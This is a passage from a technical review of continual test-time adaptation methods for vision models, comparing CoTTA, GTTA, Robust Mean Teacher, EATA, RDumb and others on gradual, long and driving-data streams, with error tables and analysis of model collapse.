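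On CIFAR-10-C, by contrast, CoTTA's error was about 44% over 20 abrupt passes, compared with 16.2% over one pass. The 20-pass runs used smaller batches and weaker restoration than the original, so they don't show what nine passes with the original settings would do. Still, length is a poor explanation for CoTTA's improvement on the CIFAR-10-C ramp, and the milder stages are a better one.

A cleaner test would keep all nine stages of each corruption but scramble the milder ones:

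$$4 \to 2 \to 3 \to 1 \to 5 \to 1 \to 3 \to 2 \to 4$$

Before severity 5, the model would adapt to the same images with the same number of updates. Only the order would differ, with severity 5 following severity 1 instead of severity 4. If CoTTA's error at severity 5 stayed the same, the gradual increase in severity would not explain the improvement.

A second control could hold the corruption at severity 5 for nine stages and score only the fifth stage. This would show whether adapting to milder corruption first works better than the same amount of adaptation at severity 5. Marsden and colleagues ran neither control.

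### Easy corruptions first

In a second paper, *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, Döbler, Marsden and Yang (2022) came closer to a controlled test. They again used the 15 corruptions at severity 5 and sorted them by the source model's error. One stream ran from the hardest corruption to the easiest, and the other ran in reverse. Both streams had the same images, severity and number of updates.

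Each cell gives the average error with the hardest corruptions first, then with the easiest first. The averaged teacher in the last row is a simplified version of CoTTA, without augmentation averaging or restoration:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.6% → 20.2% | 66.9% → 52.1% | 62.8% → 60.2% |
| AdaContrast | 18.8% → 17.9% | 33.7% → 32.6% | 66.3% → 60.2% |
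| GTTA with mixup | 17.6% → 17.4% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 60.2% → 58.8% |
| Averaged teacher | 19.2% → 17.1% | 32.4% → 30.5% | 66.4% → 61.2% |

Starting with easy corruptions lowers the error in every case except Tent on CIFAR-10-C. For the averaged teacher, the error falls by 2 to 5 points. Some of the benefit of the severity ramp may therefore come from its easy start. Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C falls by 15 points to 52.1%, which is still far above the 35.4% of batch-norm re-estimation.

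This experiment tests the direction of the change, not its smoothness. Reversing a sequence keeps the distances between neighbouring corruptions the same and changes only the size of the first step away from the source data. The results support adapting to easy conditions before hard ones, but they don't show that many small steps work better than a few large ones.

### GTTA's artificial intermediate domains

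If gradual change helps, a method could try to create it when the stream has none. GTTA does this by training on source images altered to lie between the source data and the current test batch. It can make these images in two ways.

The mixup version blends each source image with the test image that has the most similar predicted class probabilities, to avoid mixing different classes, such as a lorry and a ship. The source image supplies the label, so a poor match makes the blend less useful but doesn't make its label wrong.

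The style-transfer version keeps the content of a source image but gives it the appearance of a test image. A frozen network computes features *z<sub>s</sub>* for the source image, and GTTA rescales each channel:

$$\tilde{z} = \sigma_t\,\frac{z_s - \mu_s}{\sigma_s} + \mu_t$$

Here μ<sub>s</sub> and σ<sub>s</sub> are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the source image, and μ<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> are those in the test image. For example, if a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the source image, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the test image, a source value of 12, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 5. A second network, the decoder, turns the rescaled features back into an image. The decoder trains on source data in advance and keeps learning during the test stream.

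GTTA also trains on pseudo-labels for the test images, but only those above a confidence threshold. The threshold is a running average, and each batch moves it towards the square root of the batch's average confidence. For example, an average confidence of 64% moves it towards 80%. This lets the threshold adjust when a new corruption makes the model less confident.

Marsden and colleagues tested these parts on the abrupt sequence, with one update per batch. ImageNet-R, in the last column, contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet classes. These are error rates:

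| Training data | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (batch-norm re-estimation) | 20.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| All pseudo-labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 81.9% | 61.2% |
| Confident pseudo-labels | 18.4% | 32.0% | 66.6% | 55.7% |
| Confident pseudo-labels and unaltered source images | 18.1% | 30.5% | 65.2% | 55.4% |
| Confident pseudo-labels and mixup images | 17.2% | 30.4% | 60.3% | 56.4% |
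| Confident pseudo-labels and style-transfer images | Not tested | Not tested | 59.7% | 53.8% |

The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of adding blending to ordinary source replay, which means training on labelled source images again. Blending lowers the error by 4.9 points on ImageNet-C but makes almost no difference on CIFAR-100-C, so most of the improvement there comes from the labelled source data. Adding source replay to Tent also lowered its CIFAR-100-C error from 60.9% to 31.2%, without any intermediate images.

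Mixup makes results slightly worse on ImageNet-R. Marsden and colleagues explain that a linear blend suits corruptions that add something to an image, such as noise, snow or fog. Blending a photograph with a drawing does not produce a style halfway between the two. Style transfer works better on these images.

The blends matter most when the model is updated more times on each batch. With four updates per batch on ImageNet-C, training on confident pseudo-labels and unaltered source images gives an error of 88.9%, and replacing the unaltered images with blends lowers it to 57.1%.

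GTTA also has a lower error at severity 5 in the gradual sequence than in the abrupt one. Its improvement is about the same as CoTTA's on CIFAR-10-C but smaller on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. With one update per batch, GTTA with mixup has an error 2.4 points lower than CoTTA's on the abrupt ImageNet-C sequence but 8.7 points higher at severity 5 of the gradual one. Perhaps artificial intermediate images add less when the stream already contains real ones. GTTA also has no averaged teacher, so it can't benefit from the extra updates in the same way as CoTTA.

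### Robust Mean Teacher's symmetric loss

Robust Mean Teacher keeps CoTTA's averaged teacher but changes the student's loss. With *q<sub>c</sub>* as the teacher's probability for class *c* and *p<sub>c</sub>* as the student's, the symmetric cross-entropy is

$$L = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c - \sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

The first sum is CoTTA's consistency loss. The second swaps the roles of the two predictions.

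Döbler and colleagues motivate the change with an example of gradual drift. After a small shift, the student and teacher may both still classify images correctly, but with less confidence. If their predictions agree exactly, CoTTA's loss doesn't update the student, so the class boundary stays where it is and the next small shift may move images across it.

The two-class toy classifier from earlier shows what the extra term does. The gradient with respect to the student's score *d* becomes

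$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = (p - q) - p(1-p)\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *p* and *q* are the student's and teacher's probabilities for lorry. If both are 70%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.18, so the update makes the student more confident that the image shows a lorry. When *p* = *q*, this gradient is exactly the same as Tent's. The new loss therefore brings back Tent's push towards confidence, but the teacher decides which class the push favours.

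That makes a wrong teacher more harmful. In the earlier lorry example, the student gives "lorry" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 25%. Under CoTTA's loss, the gradient pushes the student towards the right answer with a strength of 0.15. The extra term reduces this to 0.05 because the teacher also favours "ship".

In experiments, the benefits outweighed this drawback. Döbler and colleagues changed only the loss in a plain averaged teacher and tested it on the standard order of abrupt corruptions. Error fell from 18.8% to 17.9% on CIFAR-10-C, from 32.1% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100-C and from 65.9% to 62.8% on ImageNet-C.

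The new loss helped much more when easy corruptions came first. On ImageNet-C, it lowered the error by 2.9 points with the hardest corruptions first (from 66.4% to 63.5%) and by 9.7 points with the easiest first (from 61.2% to 51.5%). This fits the argument for the loss, since pushing the model towards confident predictions is safer while most of them are right.

Robust Mean Teacher has several other parts:

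- The student also learns to match the teacher on an altered copy of each test image.
- A contrastive loss pulls the features of each test image towards the nearest class average from the source data.
- The final prediction combines the student and teacher, because the student reacts to change more quickly.
- Before deployment, the student and teacher warm up on 50,000 source images.
- Source replay during the test stream is optional.

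Even the version without replay needs source data before deployment, for the warm-up and the class averages. CoTTA doesn't, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The warm-up alone lowered the error on the abrupt CIFAR-10-C sequence from 16.7% to 14.5%, though it made almost no difference on ImageNet-C.

The next table compares severity 5 error in the abrupt sequence and on the ramp, with one update per batch:

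| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 16.2% → 14.2% | 32.5% → 28.3% | 62.7% → 43.1% |
| GTTA with mixup | 17.2% → 15.0% | 30.4% → 27.6% | 60.3% → 51.8% |
| Robust Mean Teacher, no replay | 14.5% → 10.4% | 29.0% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 41.5% |
| Robust Mean Teacher, with replay | 13.9% → 9.4% | 27.6% → 24.3% | 57.9% → 40.2% |

Both versions of Robust Mean Teacher have a lower error than CoTTA in every column. Averaged over the whole ramp, however, the version without replay is clearly better only on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 9.3% against CoTTA's 10.9%. The two are nearly equal on CIFAR-100-C (26.4% against CoTTA's 26.3%), and CoTTA is slightly better on ImageNet-C (38.8% against 39.3%).

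Döbler and colleagues attribute the large improvements on ImageNet-C to how well averaged teachers exploit gradual change. Their easy-first experiment supports part of that claim, but the 18-point improvement on the ramp has the same confounds as CoTTA's improvement.

### BECoTTA and blurred boundaries

A stream can also change gradually by mixing two conditions in changing proportions. *BECoTTA* (Lee, Yoon and Hwang, 2024) introduces a driving benchmark of this kind, called Continual Gradual Shifts. As one domain ends, the probability of drawing an image from it falls and the probability for the next domain rises. Ten successive images might include nine foggy scenes and one rainy one at first, then five of each, then one foggy and nine rainy.

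As with the mixtures of rotated digits described earlier, there may be no images of intermediate conditions, so the model can't adapt gradually to heavy rain as it can to severity 5 on the ramp. A method here needs a way to treat neighbouring images differently.

BECoTTA does this by adding small trainable modules, called experts, to a frozen transformer. Each expert compresses the features *x*, applies a non-linear function *g* and expands the result again:

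$$A_i(x) = g(x W_i^{\text{down}})\,W_i^{\text{up}}$$

The compression keeps the experts small. If 512 features were compressed to 8, for instance, an expert would have 8,192 weights, compared with 262,144 for a full 512-by-512 layer.

In the full version, BECoTTA+, a classifier first estimates which kind of domain an image comes from. It is trained before deployment on source images with altered brightness, blur and other properties. Each kind of domain has its own router, which selects a few experts and adds their weighted outputs to the features. BECoTTA then minimises entropy, as Tent does, but it uses only confident predictions and updates only the modules it added. A foggy image and the rainy image that follows it can therefore update different sets of experts.

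During preparation, another loss term strengthens the link between domains and experts by maximising their mutual information:

$$\sum_d \sum_i P(A_i, d)\,\log\frac{P(A_i, d)}{P(A_i)\,P(d)}$$

The sum is zero if every domain uses the experts in the same proportions, and it grows as the experts specialise. Similar domains such as snow and fog can still share experts.

Lee and colleagues report that BECoTTA outperforms earlier methods under both abrupt and gradual shifts. Their main comparison repeats abrupt changes of weather and location over ten rounds and scores each method by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Tent scored 42.7%, CoTTA 50.3%, BECoTTA between 50.6% and 51.3% depending on its size, and BECoTTA+ between 51.9% and 54.2%.

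The experts alone therefore improve on CoTTA by at most one point, though they use far fewer trainable parameters. The larger gain depends on preparing the model with altered source images. These results also provide little evidence about blurred boundaries, since the domains in that comparison don't overlap.

Maharana and colleagues point out that each domain in Continual Gradual Shifts still lasts a long time and that mixed batches make up only a small fraction of the data. An average over the whole stream would therefore largely measure performance on unmixed batches. Scoring the transitions separately would test the routers better.

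### Varying the speed of change

Recent benchmarks have mostly varied other properties of the stream. DPCore's 2025 test changes how often the domain switches. According to Maharana and colleagues, ReservoirTTA, also from 2025, adds domains that return in a regular or irregular order. In its third type of stream, Continuously Changing Corruptions, conditions change in small increments over a very long time.

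Marsden and colleagues varied speed directly, using a simulated drive from their CarlaTTA benchmark in which the weather and the time of day change. They produced faster versions by skipping frames and slower ones by recording more frames per cycle. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only the frames that all versions had in common. GTTA with style transfer achieved these overlap scores, where higher is better:

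| Speed of change | Overlap with true regions |
|---|---|
| Four times the standard speed | 53.0% |
| Twice the standard speed | 55.2% |
| Standard speed | 55.6% |
| Half the standard speed | 57.0% |
| A quarter of the standard speed | 56.3% |

Batch-norm re-estimation scored 49.1% on the same frames. GTTA therefore helped at every speed, and it generally helped more when conditions changed slowly.

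Because GTTA updates once per frame, the slowest version also gave it 16 times as many updates as the fastest. The extra updates could explain much of the improvement, and perhaps also the slight drop at the slowest speed if they eventually became harmful. Adding frames with steady weather to the faster drives would have equalised the number of updates while keeping the changes fast.

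## Experiments on very long test streams

The standard ImageNet-C stream of 75,000 images is short compared with most deployments. A camera recording ten images per second would produce that many in about two hours. Several groups have therefore tested whether methods that improve a model at first still help after hundreds of thousands or millions of images.

### Continuously Changing Corruptions

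Press and colleagues built the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark, with 7.5 million images per run. A camera recording 10 frames per second would need almost nine days to capture that many. Each image can combine two ImageNet-C corruptions. Over successive images, one weakens as the other strengthens, so motion blur might give way to Gaussian noise and then to snow.

The steps are finer than on the severity ramp. Severity runs from 0 to 5 in increments of 0.25, and each step changes only one of the two corruptions by one increment.

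The benchmark also keeps the difficulty nearly constant. Press and colleagues applied every pair of corruptions, at every pair of severities, to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on the resulting 463 million images. Each run follows a path along which that accuracy stays close to a target of 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). As the motion blur fades, for example, enough noise replaces it to keep the network's accuracy about the same.

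The stream has 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each step, and fewer images per step means faster change. On the medium split, moving from one corruption to the next takes 34 steps on average, or about 34,000 images at the fastest speed and 170,000 at the slowest. Every run has the same total length, so a slower run contains fewer transitions but gives the model the same number of updates. This avoids the main problem with the simulated drives described earlier, where slower change also meant more updates. Three corruption orders for each combination of speed and difficulty give 27 runs.

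The streams are less varied than their length suggests because all the images come from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each photograph appears about 150 times in a run, randomly cropped and mirrored.

### Which methods collapse

The next table gives average accuracies for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64. The abrupt stream contains the usual 15 corruptions at severity 5, with 50,000 images each, and its results are averaged over ten orderings of the corruptions. ETA is EATA without its weight penalty, and RDumb is ETA with regular resets.

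| Method | Abrupt, 750,000 images | Continuous, easy | Continuous, medium | Continuous, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

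Tent and CoTTA collapse on all three difficulty splits. On the medium split, Tent classifies about 105,000 of the 7.5 million images correctly, fewer than the 117,000 it gets right on the abrupt stream, which is a tenth as long. ETA does well on the abrupt stream but collapses on the medium and hard splits. Only EATA and RDumb beat batch-norm re-estimation on all three splits.

Smooth change is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. CoTTA improved greatly on the severity ramp, where each corruption began in a mild form. On this stream the difficulty never drops, and on the medium split more than four-fifths of the source model's predictions are wrong throughout. The stream is also 11 times as long as the ImageNet-C ramp, so the lack of easy stages may not be the only reason CoTTA fails.

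Press and colleagues report only averages over the three speeds. The variation between the nine medium runs gives a rough idea of the effect of speed. Although speed varies fivefold across these runs, the reported spread in accuracy is only 0.2 points for Tent, 0.4 for CoTTA and 1.4 for RDumb. However, accuracy can vary only a little between runs once a method has collapsed.

Sójka and colleagues tested the medium split only at the fastest speed. Tent's accuracy was 1.2%, CoTTA's 8.3%, EATA's 36.3% and RDumb's 37.0%, each within two percentage points of the average over all speeds. Neither study suggests that slower change would have prevented Tent or CoTTA from failing.

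### EATA's filters and weight penalty

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced EATA in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. Like Tent, it lowers entropy by updating the normalisation scales and shifts, but it trains only on selected images. An image *x* has the weight

$$S(x) = \begin{cases} e^{H_0 - H(x)} & \text{if } H(x) < H_0 \text{ and } \cos(p, \bar{p}) < \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

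Here *H* is the entropy of the prediction, *p* is the vector of class probabilities and *p̄* is a running average of earlier predictions. The cosine measures how similar *p* and *p̄* are.

The entropy filter excludes uncertain images. Press and colleagues used the original ImageNet threshold, *H*<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 ln 1000 ≈ 2.76, which is the entropy of an even split between about 16 classes. Among the images that pass, one with an entropy of 1.0 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an entropy of 2.5. Niu and colleagues based the filter on an experiment with moderate Gaussian noise, in which adapting on the most confident images helped more than adapting on uncertain ones. Adding the images with very high entropy reduced the final accuracy.

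The similarity filter removes images whose predictions resemble the running average, because their gradients would add little. It is mainly meant to save computation, but it should also slow the drift towards a single answer. If the model started predicting "ship" for every image, the running average would move towards "ship" and the filter would exclude more of those predictions. ETA uses both filters and still collapses, so any protection this gives is limited.

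EATA also adds a penalty for moving the trained weights away from their source values:

$$\beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

The factor β sets the strength of the penalty. The importance ω<sub>i</sub> is the Fisher information of weight *i*, the average squared gradient of the loss on the model's own pseudo-labels for a small set of unshifted images. The penalty therefore resists changes to weights that strongly affect predictions on such images and leaves the others freer to adapt, whereas CoTTA's random restoration treats all weights alike.

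On the medium continuous split, accuracy is 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it. Shorter tests on shifted images can show no such benefit. On the abrupt stream in the table, ETA, which lacks the penalty, is 2 points ahead of EATA. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) reports that the two have comparable accuracy on shifted data, although EATA is much more accurate on clean images.

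The best penalty strength also depends on the test. In a search on four other ImageNet-C corruptions, β = 100 did better than the default of 2,000. The weaker penalty raised accuracy on the abrupt stream from 41.8% to 46.7%, but lowered it on the hard continuous split from 8.7% to 3.8%, below the accuracy of batch-norm re-estimation.

EATA can also collapse. With a ViT-B/16, its accuracy was 44.4% on the abrupt stream, above the source model's 40.1%, but 38.5% on the medium continuous split, below the source model's 42.0%. Doubling the penalty reduced EATA's accuracy on that split to 16.5%. RDumb reached 50.2%.

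Press and colleagues estimated the importance of each weight in EATA from the first 2,000 images of the test stream, because the official code uses clean ImageNet images, which a test-time method isn't supposed to have. Their EATA results may therefore differ from those of the official version.

### RDumb's regular resets

RDumb trains with ETA's loss and resets all the learned weights to their source values every 1,000 updates, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64. It does not try to detect domain changes. On the medium split, it resets about once every two transitions at the fastest speed and two or three times per transition at the slowest.

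Press and colleagues chose the interval using the same four extra corruptions, at severity 5. They repeated each possible order of the four until the stream reached 750,000 images:

| Updates between resets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 125 | 42.1% |
| 250 | 44.4% |
| 500 | 46.0% |
| 1,000 | 46.7% |
| 1,500 | 46.5% |
| 2,000 | 46.4% |

Resetting reduces accuracy only slightly because ETA learns quickly. On a single corruption, its accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. An interval of 125 updates resets the model before it reaches that peak. With an interval of 1,000 updates, the model spends about a fifth of the time relearning. On this stream, accuracy varies by less than a percentage point for intervals between 500 and 2,000 updates.

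Sójka and colleagues object that accuracy drops sharply after every reset, whereas a deployed system should perform consistently. They add that one fixed reset interval is unlikely to suit every stream. In networks with batch normalisation, accuracy drops only to the level of batch-norm re-estimation, because RDumb still takes its mean and variance from the current batch after a reset.

That minimum accuracy may be too low. On the abrupt ImageNet-C stream, batch-norm re-estimation is 15 points less accurate than RDumb's average. At ten images per second, 200 updates take about 21 minutes, which is a long time for a car to drive with a partly adapted model. A second copy of the model that starts adapting before each reset might avoid the drop in accuracy, but it would require extra computation.

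RDumb's lead over EATA also depends on the test. In the experiments by Sójka and colleagues, RDumb was far more accurate on 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C (81.1%, against 61.6% for EATA) but slightly less accurate on 20 passes of ImageNet-C (41.7% against 43.3%). With batches of 10, EATA was also more accurate on Continuously Changing Corruptions (29.7%, against 28.1% for RDumb).

### The same method at different lengths

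Tent's results on ImageNet-C show how much a verdict can depend on the length of the stream. Every experiment in this table uses abrupt changes between the same 15 corruptions at severity 5:

| Study | Stream | Tent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marsden and colleagues | One pass, 75,000 images | 37.4% |
| Sójka and colleagues | One pass of the standard sequence | 37.3% |
| Press and colleagues | One pass, 750,000 images | 15.6% |
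| Sójka and colleagues | 20 passes of the standard sequence | 11.1% |

The source model's accuracy is 18.0% in all three studies, and batch-norm re-estimation reaches 31.4% or 31.5%. Tent beats re-estimation by 6 percentage points on the short stream but does worse than the unadapted source model on the longer ones.

The other settings can't explain much of the difference. All three studies use a ResNet-50 and batches of 64, and Press's and Sójka's groups use the same optimiser and learning rate for Tent. Press and colleagues average over ten orders of the corruptions instead of one, but the spread between those orders is 3.5 points, compared with the 22-point gap.

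Press and colleagues lengthen the stream by using ten times as many images of each corruption, while the 20-pass test in Sójka's study keeps each domain the same length and repeats the changes. Tent collapses in both, which suggests that the total number of updates is the main cause. The comparison within Sójka's study is the clearest evidence for this because only the number of passes changes.

CoTTA follows a different pattern. Its accuracy rose from 36.8% over one pass to 52.8% over 20, but was only 34.0% on the 750,000-image stream and about 8% on the medium continuous split. Repeated training on the same photographs may explain the difference, as it may on the CIFAR-10-C ramp. The 20-pass stream repeats every corrupted image, whereas the 750,000-image stream shows each one only once. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, repeating a short benchmark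 is a poor substitute for a long stream of new images.

Studies disagree about whether Tent collapses on long CIFAR-10-C streams. Press and colleagues found that it had not collapsed even after 100 million images. Sójka and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.8% over one pass but 20.1% over 20 passes, far below the source model's 56.5%. Maharana and colleagues also write that Tent's error can exceed 50% after ten rounds. Sójka's group used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Press's group used a different optimiser and a lower rate in its main experiments, and lists no separate settings for CIFAR. A lower learning rate could explain the disagreement, but this is a guess.

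### Averaged and fixed teachers

Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging the teacher only delays error accumulation, because the student's mistakes eventually reach the teacher anyway. They instead keep the teacher fixed at the source weights. The student still learns, and the system uses its predictions.

The experiments tested the idea with CoTTA's consistency loss and AdaContrast's contrastive loss. With the consistency loss, the teacher predicts on an altered copy of each image, so the student can learn from it even when the two have the same weights. Averaged and fixed teachers both re-estimate their batch-norm statistics, so a fixed teacher still adapts to the current batch, but only through these statistics.

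To isolate the effect of the teacher, Sójka and colleagues removed every other part of the methods, including random restoration. These are the student's accuracies with a ResNet-50. The last column uses the medium split at its fastest speed:

| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | Continuously Changing Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
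| Batch-norm re-estimation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

With an averaged teacher, accuracy began to fall only after the second or third pass, so the usual single pass would not have revealed the problem. The fixed teacher avoided collapse with both losses. With the consistency loss, it raised accuracy on the continuous stream from 1.6% to 27.2%, but this was no better than the 27.3% from batch-norm re-estimation. The contrastive loss improved on re-estimation by 4.5 points.

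Putting a fixed teacher into the full version of CoTTA helped on some streams and hurt on others:

| Stream | Averaged teacher | Fixed teacher | Batch-norm re-estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one pass | 82.2% | 68.6% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | 56.0% | 68.3% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet-C, one pass | 36.8% | 31.7% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 passes | 52.8% | 35.4% | 31.4% |
| Continuously Changing Corruptions | 8.3% | 26.3% | 27.3% |

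The fixed teacher makes CoTTA's accuracy much less dependent on the length of the stream, but it limits what the student can learn. On 20 passes of ImageNet-C, it lowers accuracy by 17 points. Sójka and colleagues attribute this loss to the teacher keeping the student too close to the source model.

They also tried fixed teachers in AdaContrast, RoTTA and PETAL. RoTTA learns from a stored, class-balanced selection of test images, while PETAL is a variant of CoTTA. Across five long benchmarks and two batch sizes, 21 of the 40 runs with averaged teachers ended at least one point below the source model, as did three runs with fixed teachers. The numbers are 23 and five if collapse means any shortfall, as it does here.

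Two further measurements support their account of error accumulation. The first is the share of images that the source model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong. It rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers but stayed level when the teacher was fixed. The second is the effective rank of the student's features, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use. It fell substantially in four of six collapses with batches of 64, meaning that the features of different images became increasingly similar.

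A slower average postpones the decline. On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA with a teacher factor of 0.9999 beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes but had fallen below it by 100. One pass takes about 2,340 updates, after which the starting weights still make up 79% of this teacher's average, so single-pass results come from a teacher that has changed little. The starting weights' share drops below 1% after 20 passes.

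Letting the teacher adapt for one pass and then freezing it was a useful compromise in several cases. With this schedule, CoTTA reached 45.0% on 20 passes of ImageNet-C and 72.0% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 35.4% and 68.3% for a teacher fixed from the start. On DomainNet-126, however, it reached 49.1%, compared with 56.0% for the fixed teacher. The best time to freeze the teacher evidently varies, and a deployed system has no labels to help find it.

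### The disagreement over teacher-student stability

Maharana and colleagues view these methods more favourably in their July 2026 survey. They write that CoTTA and PETAL perform consistently over many rounds, and call a teacher factor of 0.999 a robust default that prevents the teacher from collapsing.

Sójka and colleagues summarise the survey as suggesting that the teacher-student framework inherently prevents collapse, which is slightly stronger than the survey's own claim. Maharana and colleagues credit long-run stability to random restoration, not to the averaged teacher alone, and warn that a rapid, severe shift can make the teacher wrong and lead the student to reinforce its errors.

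Even the more careful claim fits poorly with the 20-pass results. With restoration switched on, CoTTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C still fell from 82.2% to 56.0%. Changing the restoration probability to 0.1 raised accuracy to 73.1% on CIFAR-10-C but lowered it from 52.8% to 29.0% on ImageNet-C. CoTTA may well be stable over ten rounds with its original settings, but the results on longer streams are a strong reason not to assume it is stable in general.

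### ROID and adaptive resets

ROID, a 2024 method by Marsden, Döbler and Yang, keeps the source model involved without using it as a teacher. As Sójka and colleagues describe it, ROID continually averages the source weights with the weights that gradient steps have changed. In its simplest form, this average is

$$\theta \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_0$$

With *a* = 0.99, ROID moves every weight 1% of the way back to its source value after each update. CoTTA's random restoration at *r* = 0.01 has the same effect on average. ROID mixes in the source weights at the same rate however long the stream runs, which CoTTA's teacher average does not do.

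This makes ROID a continuous counterpart to RDumb. If every update pushed a weight equally far in the same direction, its distance from its source value would level off at about 99 updates' worth of movement under ROID, much as it does with random restoration. Under RDumb, the distance would grow to 1,000 updates' worth and then drop to zero at the reset. ROID should therefore avoid the sudden loss of accuracy that follows a reset, but it also continually undoes part of the useful adaptation.

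Resets can also depend on the model's behaviour. SAR restores the source weights when a running average of the model's entropy falls below a threshold, since extremely confident predictions are a sign of collapse. In tests by Sójka and colleagues, SAR scored 22.3% on Continuously Changing Corruptions, above the source model but below batch-norm re-estimation and well below RDumb's 37.0%. SAR and RDumb use different losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reset rule. Still, an entropy threshold may trigger a reset late, because a model's accuracy can fall long before all its predictions become extremely confident.

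PETAL adapts which weights it restores to their source values, rather than when it restores them. It uses Fisher information to select the weights that matter least to the model's predictions. Its accuracy on the continuous stream was 13.1%, better than CoTTA's 8.3% but below the source model's 16.8%.

Another approach, which Maharana and colleagues call on-demand adaptation, updates the model only after detecting a significant shift. Updating less often should slow the accumulation of errors. Abrupt shifts, such as when a car leaves a tunnel, are easier to detect than gradual ones, such as when a stream changes by a quarter of a severity level at a time.

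### Domains that return

Many real conditions recur, such as night, rain and rush-hour traffic. PeTTA, which Hoang, Vo and Do proposed in 2024, addresses long streams with recurring conditions. It compares the model's current features with stored statistics from the source data. As the two diverge, it updates the teacher more slowly and strengthens a penalty that keeps the student near the source model. It also keeps a class-balanced memory of test images.

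Sójka and colleagues compared PeTTA with simpler methods, using batches of 64. These are accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | Continuously Changing Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 79.1% | 31.4% | 27.3% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| PeTTA | 83.7% | 36.9% | 13.4% |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 23.6% |

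PeTTA works well when the same 15 corruptions keep returning, the setting it was designed for, but collapses on the continuous stream. Perhaps its teacher can settle on weights that suit a fixed set of conditions but can't adapt fast enough when the combinations constantly change. Poor tuning could also have contributed, since Sójka's group added PeTTA to a shared codebase and used one learning rate for every dataset.

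ReservoirTTA (2025) keeps several adapted models instead of using one for every condition. It groups incoming images by visual style, creates a new model when it detects a new domain, and sends later images to the model that suits them best. The weights learned in one condition remain available when that condition returns, as DPCore's prompts do.

Splitting the stream this way also reduces the number of updates each model receives. With one model for each of the 15 corruptions, each model would receive only as many updates in 20 passes as a single shared model receives in 1.3 passes. Harmful updates would then build up much more slowly, but splitting the stream would not remove them. The approach also works better when domains recur than when new ones keep appearing, since new domains would require either more and more models or models that each cover a wide range of conditions.

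## Tests on driving, video and other streams with correlated data

Most corruption experiments use unrelated photographs in shuffled order, so neighbouring images share a distortion but little else. In video from a car, consecutive frames look nearly the same, one class of object can fill the view for minutes, and the system may have to predict on one frame at a time. Researchers have tested Tent and CoTTA on simulated and recorded drives, object videos and sensor readings. These tests all replay stored data, so they do not measure how the methods perform in a deployed system.

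### Simulated drives in changing weather

Marsden and colleagues built CarlaTTA with the driving simulator CARLA. They trained the source model on 3,500 images, recorded at noon in clear weather, to label every pixel of a street scene. Three test drives of 1,200 frames each pass through a day-night cycle, fog or rain. A "dynamic" drive of 6,000 frames combines all three, and a "highway" drive adds a change of scenery.

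They scored predictions by mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). For each class *c*, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\text{pixels that are both predicted as } c \text{ and truly } c}{\text{pixels that are predicted as } c \text{, truly } c \text{, or both}}$$

and mIoU is the average over classes. If a lorry covers 100 pixels and the model labels 100 pixels as lorry, 80 of them correctly, the score is 80/120, or 67%. Higher is better, and a small class counts as much as a large one.

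Every method started from the same ResNet-101 segmentation network, which scored 78.4% on clear images:

| Method | Day-night | Fog | Rain | Dynamic | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 58.4% | 52.8% | 71.8% | 46.6% | 28.7% |
| Batch-norm re-estimation | 62.0% | 56.8% | 71.4% | 52.6% | 32.8% |
| Running average of batch statistics | 63.4% | 58.3% | 73.4% | 53.9% | 31.9% |
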